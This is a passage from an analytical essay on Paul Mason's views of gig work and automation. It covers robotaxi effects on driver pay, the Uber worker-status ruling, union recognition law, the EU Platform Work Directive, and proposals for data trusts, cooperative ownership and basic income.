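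The pattern is less clear in the other cities. Robotaxis had the same estimated share of bookings in Los Angeles as in San Francisco, yet the fee rate in Los Angeles barely moved. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that drivers there have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. In Atlanta the fee rate fell sharply, even though Waymo launched only through Uber's app and so hardly competed with Uber for customers. Gridwise says it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. San Francisco's quarterly figure also depends on how many hours drivers worked, and it may exclude those who gave up driving.

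The evidence for Atlanta's drivers is even thinner. Their union reports falling incomes based on members' screenshots and accepts that fuel and insurance costs may have contributed, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

### Replaced by machines or managed by them

Craig Gent, who studies work in warehouses and delivery, rejects the idea that robots will take most practical jobs. In his book *Cyberboss*, quoted by Phipps in *Managed by robots*, he writes that "human workers are simply cheaper, more reliable and easier to replace than robots". He argues that computers increasingly manage workers instead of replacing them. He describes smart goggles that steer people around warehouses and a patented Amazon bracelet designed to nudge a worker's hand towards the right shelf.

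Gent and Mason agree that employers choose people over machines because people are cheap. Gent adds that software helps to keep them cheap by getting more work out of each person. In the car-wash example, if closer supervision let four workers do the work of five, the wage at which the machine becomes worthwhile would rise from £6.25 to £8.33 an hour. They differ over how long this can last. Mason treats cheap labour as a policy failure that higher wages would end, after which automation would go ahead. Gent's general claim looks sound for warehouses, but robotaxis are already a substantial exception, even though algorithms manage taxi drivers very closely.

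Benanav disagrees with the theory behind Mason's long-term forecast. He notes that predictions of a workless future appeared in the 1830s and returned in the 1930s, 1950s, 1980s and 2010s. He accepts that there are too few good jobs, but attributes this to slow economic growth alongside ordinary technical change. He argues that people who can't afford to be unemployed take whatever work they can find, which leads to mass underemployment. This explains the car wash at least as well as Mason does, because it shows why so many people were available to wash cars by hand. Benanav's scepticism about the technology now looks less convincing. In 2019 he still listed self-driving cars among the systems that couldn't do the job without human intervention.

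Taxi driving has itself absorbed workers who lost other jobs. In *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities*, a column of July 2026, Ali recalls that his father was one of 2,000 workers Vauxhall made redundant in Luton in 2002, and that many of them, particularly South Asians, turned to taxi work. If robotaxis take over this work, former drivers will look for other jobs that need little training. Some may end up washing cars by hand, which would hold down wages in that trade. Automating taxis could then delay the automation of car washing, a possibility that Mason's column leaves out.

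Huws (2016), a scholar of digital labour, objected in *Driverless Uber cars are coming to disrupt the sharing economy* that, as the rest of the title puts it, "capitalism carries on as usual". Waymo's record so far supports her view. Alphabet owns the cars and collects the fares, while people still do low-paid work around them. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, describes former drivers cleaning and servicing the robotaxis. Fortune (2026) reported that other people earn money by finding cars and shutting doors that passengers have left open, or as much as $80 for towing a stranded car. None of this is evidence against Mason's hope that society will eventually take over such systems, but driverless cars haven't brought that closer.

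### Mason's simulation of 2026

Mason returned to the subject in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, written around November 2025, after the arrival of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. He wrote that some economists expect new tasks to replace old ones, so that a van driver might end up monitoring delivery drones, while others expect wages to collapse. He argued for separating income from work, cutting working hours and weakening the property rights of those who own information.

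On 24 November 2026, in *Will AI kill capitalism?*, Mason (2026) described a wargame he had built to simulate the struggle over AI in Britain. Five factions compete over six electoral cycles up to 2060: the state, established companies such as Tesco and the high-street banks, workers, the American AI giants, and China. Their tactics range from cautious coexistence to a ban on corporate ownership of AI or a mass strike against its use. The factions remember what has failed and can hold grudges. If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40% of the electorate, the state must ally with either the established companies or the American giants to avoid running out of money.

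Mason played the game with people and also ran it tens of thousands of times as a Monte Carlo simulation, which varies a model's inputs to see how often each outcome occurs. He reports that none of the starting values he chose produced a stable capitalism by 2060. In almost all the runs where the state stayed democratic, it sided with domestic business and workers against the American companies. Britain then had to accept second-rate AI and less productive firms. In "a large number of instances" it became postcapitalist.

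Changing the starting values tests whether the result depends on them, but not whether it depends on the rules, which Mason wrote. He also chose variables similar to those of the AI company Anthropic, whose most extreme scenario for the United States has growth of 15% and unemployment of 11% by 2030. According to Mason, the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, puts the gain in British productivity at no more than 0.8% over ten years. In a game built around that estimate, capitalism might look quite durable. The simulation is useful for showing which alliances follow from his assumptions, but it is weak evidence that capitalism will end.

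Mason's basic view of work has changed little. In the car-wash column he already accepted that technology was automating tasks faster than it created new ones, and he still expects wages to stop being the main way people make a living. But his attitude to automation has changed. In 2016 he wanted higher wages to push British companies into automating faster. In the 2026 game, workers can strike to keep AI out, and a democratic Britain stays independent by letting its companies fall behind.

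## The remedies: employment rights, unions, regulation and ownership

The strikes and alliances in Mason's game are imaginary, but courts and governments have tried several of the remedies he has proposed for platform work since 2015.

### Employment rights

In October 2016, Mason supported the claim of two drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, who had brought a test case against Uber with help from the GMB union. They argued that they were workers, a category in British law between employee and self-employed that entitles people to the minimum wage and paid holidays. Uber replied that it only supplied technology and took bookings on the drivers' behalf. It said that each passenger made a contract with the driver, while Uber collected the fare and kept 20% as a fee. The employment tribunal agreed with the drivers. Uber lost two appeals, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a third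 in February 2021.

According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment in *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), the written contract was the wrong place to start. Employment law protects people who have little say over their terms, and a company could otherwise remove that protection through the contract it writes. The judges looked at what Uber controlled. It set the fares and the contract terms, logged drivers off for ten minutes if they turned down or cancelled too many trips, and eventually dropped those whose passengers rated them poorly. It also kept drivers from forming any relationship with a passenger that might outlast the ride. That restriction also protects Uber's cut, since drivers who could hand out their phone numbers could take regular customers off the app.

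The court concluded that drivers could in practice earn more only by working longer while constantly meeting Uber's measures of performance. It therefore treated algorithmic management as evidence that the drivers worked for Uber, without relying on Mason's idea that prediction gives control.

Chakelian (2021) reported in *What do Uber drivers' new rights mean for the gig economy?* that Uber gave all 70,000 of its British drivers the minimum wage, holiday pay and pensions in March 2021. Nearly a quarter of them had claimed back pay within a week of the ruling. But Uber did not agree to pay for time between jobs, although the court had ruled that a driver was working whenever he was logged in, inside his licensed area and willing to accept trips.

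Suppose a driver is logged in for ten hours and Uber pays him for 5.3 of them, the proportion implied by the Oxford pay figures for the year after dynamic pricing began. At £8.72 an hour, the minimum wage at the time of the ruling, the law guarantees him £87 if waiting counts as working time and £46 if it doesn't. The average driver in the Oxford study earned more than either amount before costs, so the difference matters most on quiet days and to drivers with expensive cars.

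The Institute of Economic Affairs thought the ruling would hurt the people it was meant to help. The IEA's *The court ruling on Uber is bad news* cites a survey by economists at the Oxford Martin School in which 80% of drivers valued flexible hours above holiday pay or a guaranteed minimum wage. The paper predicted that Uber would keep fewer drivers, favour those willing to work more or less full time, raise fares and take a larger share of each fare. The number of drivers has risen instead. Uber's median commission has also risen, as predicted, but Uber introduced dynamic pricing between the ruling and the increase.

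The IEA assumed, however, that Uber would have to pay drivers for waiting. A company that pays people to wait has a reason to limit how many log in, and someone logged in to two apps could be paid twice for the same hour. The IEA's objection is strongest against pay for waiting time, the part of the judgment that Uber declined to apply. Holiday pay and a minimum wage for trips have not stopped drivers from choosing their hours.

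The labour lawyer Ruth Dukes and the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck welcomed the ruling but thought it far too narrow. In *Putting the brakes on the spread of indecent work* (2021), they point out that it directly covered only the claimants and others on identical contracts, and that people on other platforms would have to sue separately. Worker status also brought no protection against unfair dismissal, which a driver needs when an app closes his account. They wanted Parliament to create a single employment status with full rights, and suggested making platforms prove that someone is self-employed. Mason's support for the drivers in 2016 did not go that far.

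### A union in every workplace

Dukes and Streeck considered the right to organise the most significant short-term result of the Uber case, because only workers can use the legal procedure for making an employer negotiate. Mason had called for something stronger in his car-wash column of December 2016, "a recognised union rep in every workplace". He wanted the law to oblige Amazon, the sandwich chain Pret a Manger, courier companies and construction firms to negotiate with unions and stop repressing them. He expected this to push up wages across the economy, and suggested that national and local government could add to the pressure by paying their own staff more.

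British law has since moved partly in this direction. Baker McKenzie's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) notes that the act became law in December 2025, when union membership was 22% of employees in official figures, the lowest on record. If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order a ballot. Until April 2026 the union had to show that most of the workers it sought to represent were likely to support it, then win a majority of the votes and the backing of 40% of everyone entitled to vote. *Upcoming changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a government notice, says that a majority of votes cast is now enough.

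If Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers formed a single bargaining unit, the old rule would have required 40,000 votes in favour, from people who rarely meet. Now 6,000 would be enough if only 11,000 voted. The union would still need 10% of the drivers, or 10,000 people, as members before it could apply. Thompsons' *Trade union rights* adds that ministers can cut this threshold to as little as 2%, or 2,000 drivers. The act also gives unions a right of physical or digital access to workplaces. Osborne Clarke's *Industrial relations reforms* (2026) gives October 2026 as the start date for access. Digital access could matter a lot to drivers, who have no canteen where an organiser could meet them.

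Mason's proposal would spare workers this procedure by placing the duty on the employer from the start. Even then, a recognised union in British law can make an employer talk but can't make it agree, and the drivers' remaining option is to strike. A law that named the courier industry but left the definition of a worker unchanged would also exclude many couriers. Deliveroo's riders may send someone else to do a delivery, and for that reason the Central Arbitration Committee held that they were not workers and could not use the procedure. The Supreme Court upheld that result in November 2023.

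A union may still be unable to change the software. Collins and Atkinson (2023), in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, find that compulsory bargaining covers pay, hours and holidays, so it covers an algorithm that sets the rate for a trip but not those that allocate work, assess it or start disciplinary action. Unions often can't see how a system works. Employers also frequently buy it from a supplier with whom the union has no relationship, although this hardly applies to Uber, which runs its own app.

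Collins and Atkinson think a union doesn't need to understand the code to bargain over which data the company collects and what it may do with the results. For example, they suggest an agreement that Deliveroo riders won't be offered less work for turning down deliveries. For the Uber driver who accepted an unsuitable trip because he feared the system was ignoring him, such a promise would be more useful than an explanation of the dispatch model.

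Unions have already negotiated agreements on how companies use technology to manage workers. The GMB got the delivery company Hermes to reprogram its payment system so that couriers always received at least the minimum wage and got their bonuses without having to claim them. The agreement also gave couriers a way to challenge automated decisions. At Royal Mail, the Communication Workers Union obtained a guarantee that human decisions would remain central. Collins and Atkinson say it is unclear how well such agreements work. Uber's record is discouraging, because it introduced dynamic pricing less than two years after recognising the GMB in May 2021.

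### Regulating the platforms

In the 2018 interview with Bellver, Mason said that regulators who really defended consumers and citizens could regulate Uber and Airbnb almost out of existence. He did not say which rules would do it. He seems to have meant that these businesses could not survive if ordinary laws were enforced, rather than that cities could ban them outright, as Barcelona had banned Uber by 2015. Britain's experience counts against him, because Uber lost its most important employment case there, adopted most of what the court required and kept growing.

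Penalties have become larger, however. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. Uber can afford the fine, but it is a substantial sum, equal to about a sixth of the company's operating income for 2025.

The most ambitious attempt to regulate platform work is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It reverses the burden of proof, as Dukes and Streeck had suggested. Where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithms also protect people who really are self-employed, and address several of the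 complaints that British drivers have made about Uber.

| Complaint | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| The platform hides how it sets pay | It must disclose the main factors, their relative importance and how a person's own behaviour affects the result |
| Nobody will explain a decision | It must provide an explanation and a contact person with the authority to discuss it |
| Software closes accounts | A human being must take the decision, and the platform must give written reasons |
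| Leaving means losing a good rating | Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them |

The directive also bans some kinds of prediction. A platform may not process personal data to predict whether people will join a union or take collective action, to infer their health or to assess their emotional state. It also may not collect data about them when they are not working or offering to work. These bans address a concern close to Mason's worry about companies that anticipate behaviour. But the list of bans does not include predicting the lowest fare a driver will accept. A platform could tell drivers that their past choices affect their pay and keep adjusting that pay. The rules also do not cover Airbnb, because they exclude services whose main purpose is to share assets.

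Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other member states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, adds that unions expect some governments to use the occasion to weaken existing protection.

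Germany had not published a draft law to implement the EU Platform Work Directive by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), but it was considering whether to make platforms employ their workers directly. Food delivery companies there often use subcontractors. The directive requires states to give subcontracted workers equal protection, but Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, favour banning the practice. A presumption of employment is less useful to a courier whose legal employer is a small subcontractor rather than the platform.

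None of this binds Britain, which has left the EU. In May 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank close to the Labour Party, proposed a broader approach. Its *Strike while AI is hot* calls for a legal duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and consult the workforce about it, new bargaining rights, and seats for workers on company boards. These proposals would cover an Amazon warehouse as well as a taxi app, whereas the directive leaves out the warehouse, a gap that Collins and Atkinson had criticised in the EU's draft. Half the workers in a survey reported by IPPR (2026) had no say in decisions about AI at work, and one in five said AI was making their job worse.

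IPPR also proposes a levy to fund "portable benefits", which people could carry from job to job and spend on training, legal help or union membership. This would suit someone who drives for three apps and has no single employer to bargain with. Mason's proposal for a union representative in every workplace would help that driver less. How much the levy helped would depend on whether platforms had to pay it for people they call self-employed.

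### Who should hold the data

Mason made a more radical proposal to Bellver, that a public body, not necessarily part of the state, should hold people's basic data. Each person could grant companies or the government access and withdraw it at any time. He took Barcelona as a starting point because its government had decided to treat data from its urban systems as a public good. He wanted to end the inequality of knowledge that he thought algorithmic control depended on. Europe's data protection law had not done this, he said, because people clicked away their rights under it the first time they opened Facebook.

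His own scheme has the same weakness when applied to work. Uber can't send a driver a trip without knowing where the car is, so a driver who withdraws permission stops earning. One person's refusal makes little difference to a pricing model trained on data from 100,000 others. Drivers would gain more from a body that let them pool their records and negotiate as a group over access, much as Worker Info Exchange helped 258 drivers study their pay. A public store of everyone's basic data would also tempt hackers and governments, and Mason made it harder to trust by combining it with a single digital identity and less anonymity online.

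Mason still wanted more regulation in 2026, but his emphasis had changed. In his New World column *Yes, AI can make our lives better. Here's how*, he argues that the state will inevitably have to impose general rules on AI, as it did on railways and factories. He criticises the British government for dealing with each risk as it arises, and compares this with the light regulation of banks before the 2008 crisis. He approves of the government's policy of treating public data as a public asset, a more modest aim than taking data away from Amazon and Google, which he urged in 2018.

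Most of his suggestions are about spreading the benefits. He would give 4.2 million adults on disability benefits free access to an advanced chatbot, for less than £1 billion, or under £240 each, and let them do paid work from home by computer or phone. People in remote or run-down places could fly delivery drones over London. Much of this would presumably be gig work, with software assigning and timing each flight. In the column, he doesn't discuss who would employ these pilots or set their pay, which is surprising given that he had supported the Uber drivers.

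### Taking over the platform

Regulation leaves platforms with their existing owners. In his 2015 column *Airbnb and Uber’s sharing economy is one route to dotcommunism*, Mason asked what would happen if society took over the sharing platforms and ran them without profit. He reasoned that the cost of using a platform should fall once it is stable, and that the whole benefit could then go to customers or society. Early twentieth-century socialists had seen telephone monopolies the same way, as large organisations already built and ready to use.

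Uber's accounts show that its operating income and its spending on sales and marketing together came to $10.5 billion in 2025, or 5.4% of what customers paid. An owner that took no profit and did no marketing could therefore return about £1.09 on a £20 order, averaged over Uber's rides, meals and freight. Drivers would notice the money, but it wouldn't transform their lives. The stronger case for public or cooperative ownership is that drivers could have a say in the pay formula and the rules for closing accounts. Public ownership would not guarantee this, since a city council under pressure to keep fares low might also leave drivers waiting unpaid.

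Taking over an existing platform has one advantage over starting a rival cooperative, because the platform already has passengers and drivers. The network effect in ride-hailing is local, so a new cooperative would need to attract enough people in only one city, but it would have to cover its losses until it did.

In 2018 Mason proposed a one-paragraph law that would let any workforce run its business as a cooperative. He hoped to persuade his Labour colleagues to adopt it in government. His example was a hotel in Madrid whose low-skilled staff wore the jackets of an outside security company. The change might be fairly simple for a firm like that, which owns little besides uniforms and contracts. Uber's drivers already supply the cars, but they lack the software, the brand and the customers. A law transferring those would have to settle what the shareholders received, who took on the debts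 and whether someone who drives two evenings a month gets a vote.

### Basic services and basic income

Mason's last remedy would make people less dependent on any employer. He told Bellver that a basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, would spare the poorest people a lot of bureaucracy. But he thought that countries with strong welfare states would get better results from universal basic services: free health care, education and transport, and guaranteed housing at an affordable rent. In the United States, which he described as having no welfare state, he thought it might be easier to give everyone $6,000. An annual payment of that size to about 340 million people would cost roughly $2 trillion a year, before any savings on existing benefits. Bellver also raised the problem of cost, citing the economist Anthony Atkinson on the very high taxes a basic income could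 require.

Either policy would make it easier for gig workers to turn down a bad offer or join a strike, because they would depend less on each job to cover the rent. Yet a cash payment might also bring in more people willing to drive for a little extra income, which would let platforms pay less. Basic services carry some of the same risk. Free buses and trains would also compete with Uber for passengers, and Mason doesn't consider how this would affect drivers.

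In his 2016 column he had suggested, as a first step, running rail, broadband and energy as non-profit corporations that charged less than the cost of production. He presented this as a way to redistribute without relying entirely on taxation. But a service that sells below cost needs a subsidy, which taxpayers would normally provide. By 2026 he no longer treated services and income as alternatives for different countries. He writes in The New World that if AI destroys jobs on a large scale, Labour will have to consider both, even though the party's tradition celebrates the dignity of work.

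Both depend on a state that can raise money, which Mason himself expects to become harder. He told Bellver that at some point in the transition, which might take a century, the market would become too small to support the state. The rest of the transition would then have to happen quickly, with a great deal of voluntary and unpaid work. Nurses, bus drivers and builders would have to be willing to provide basic services without pay.
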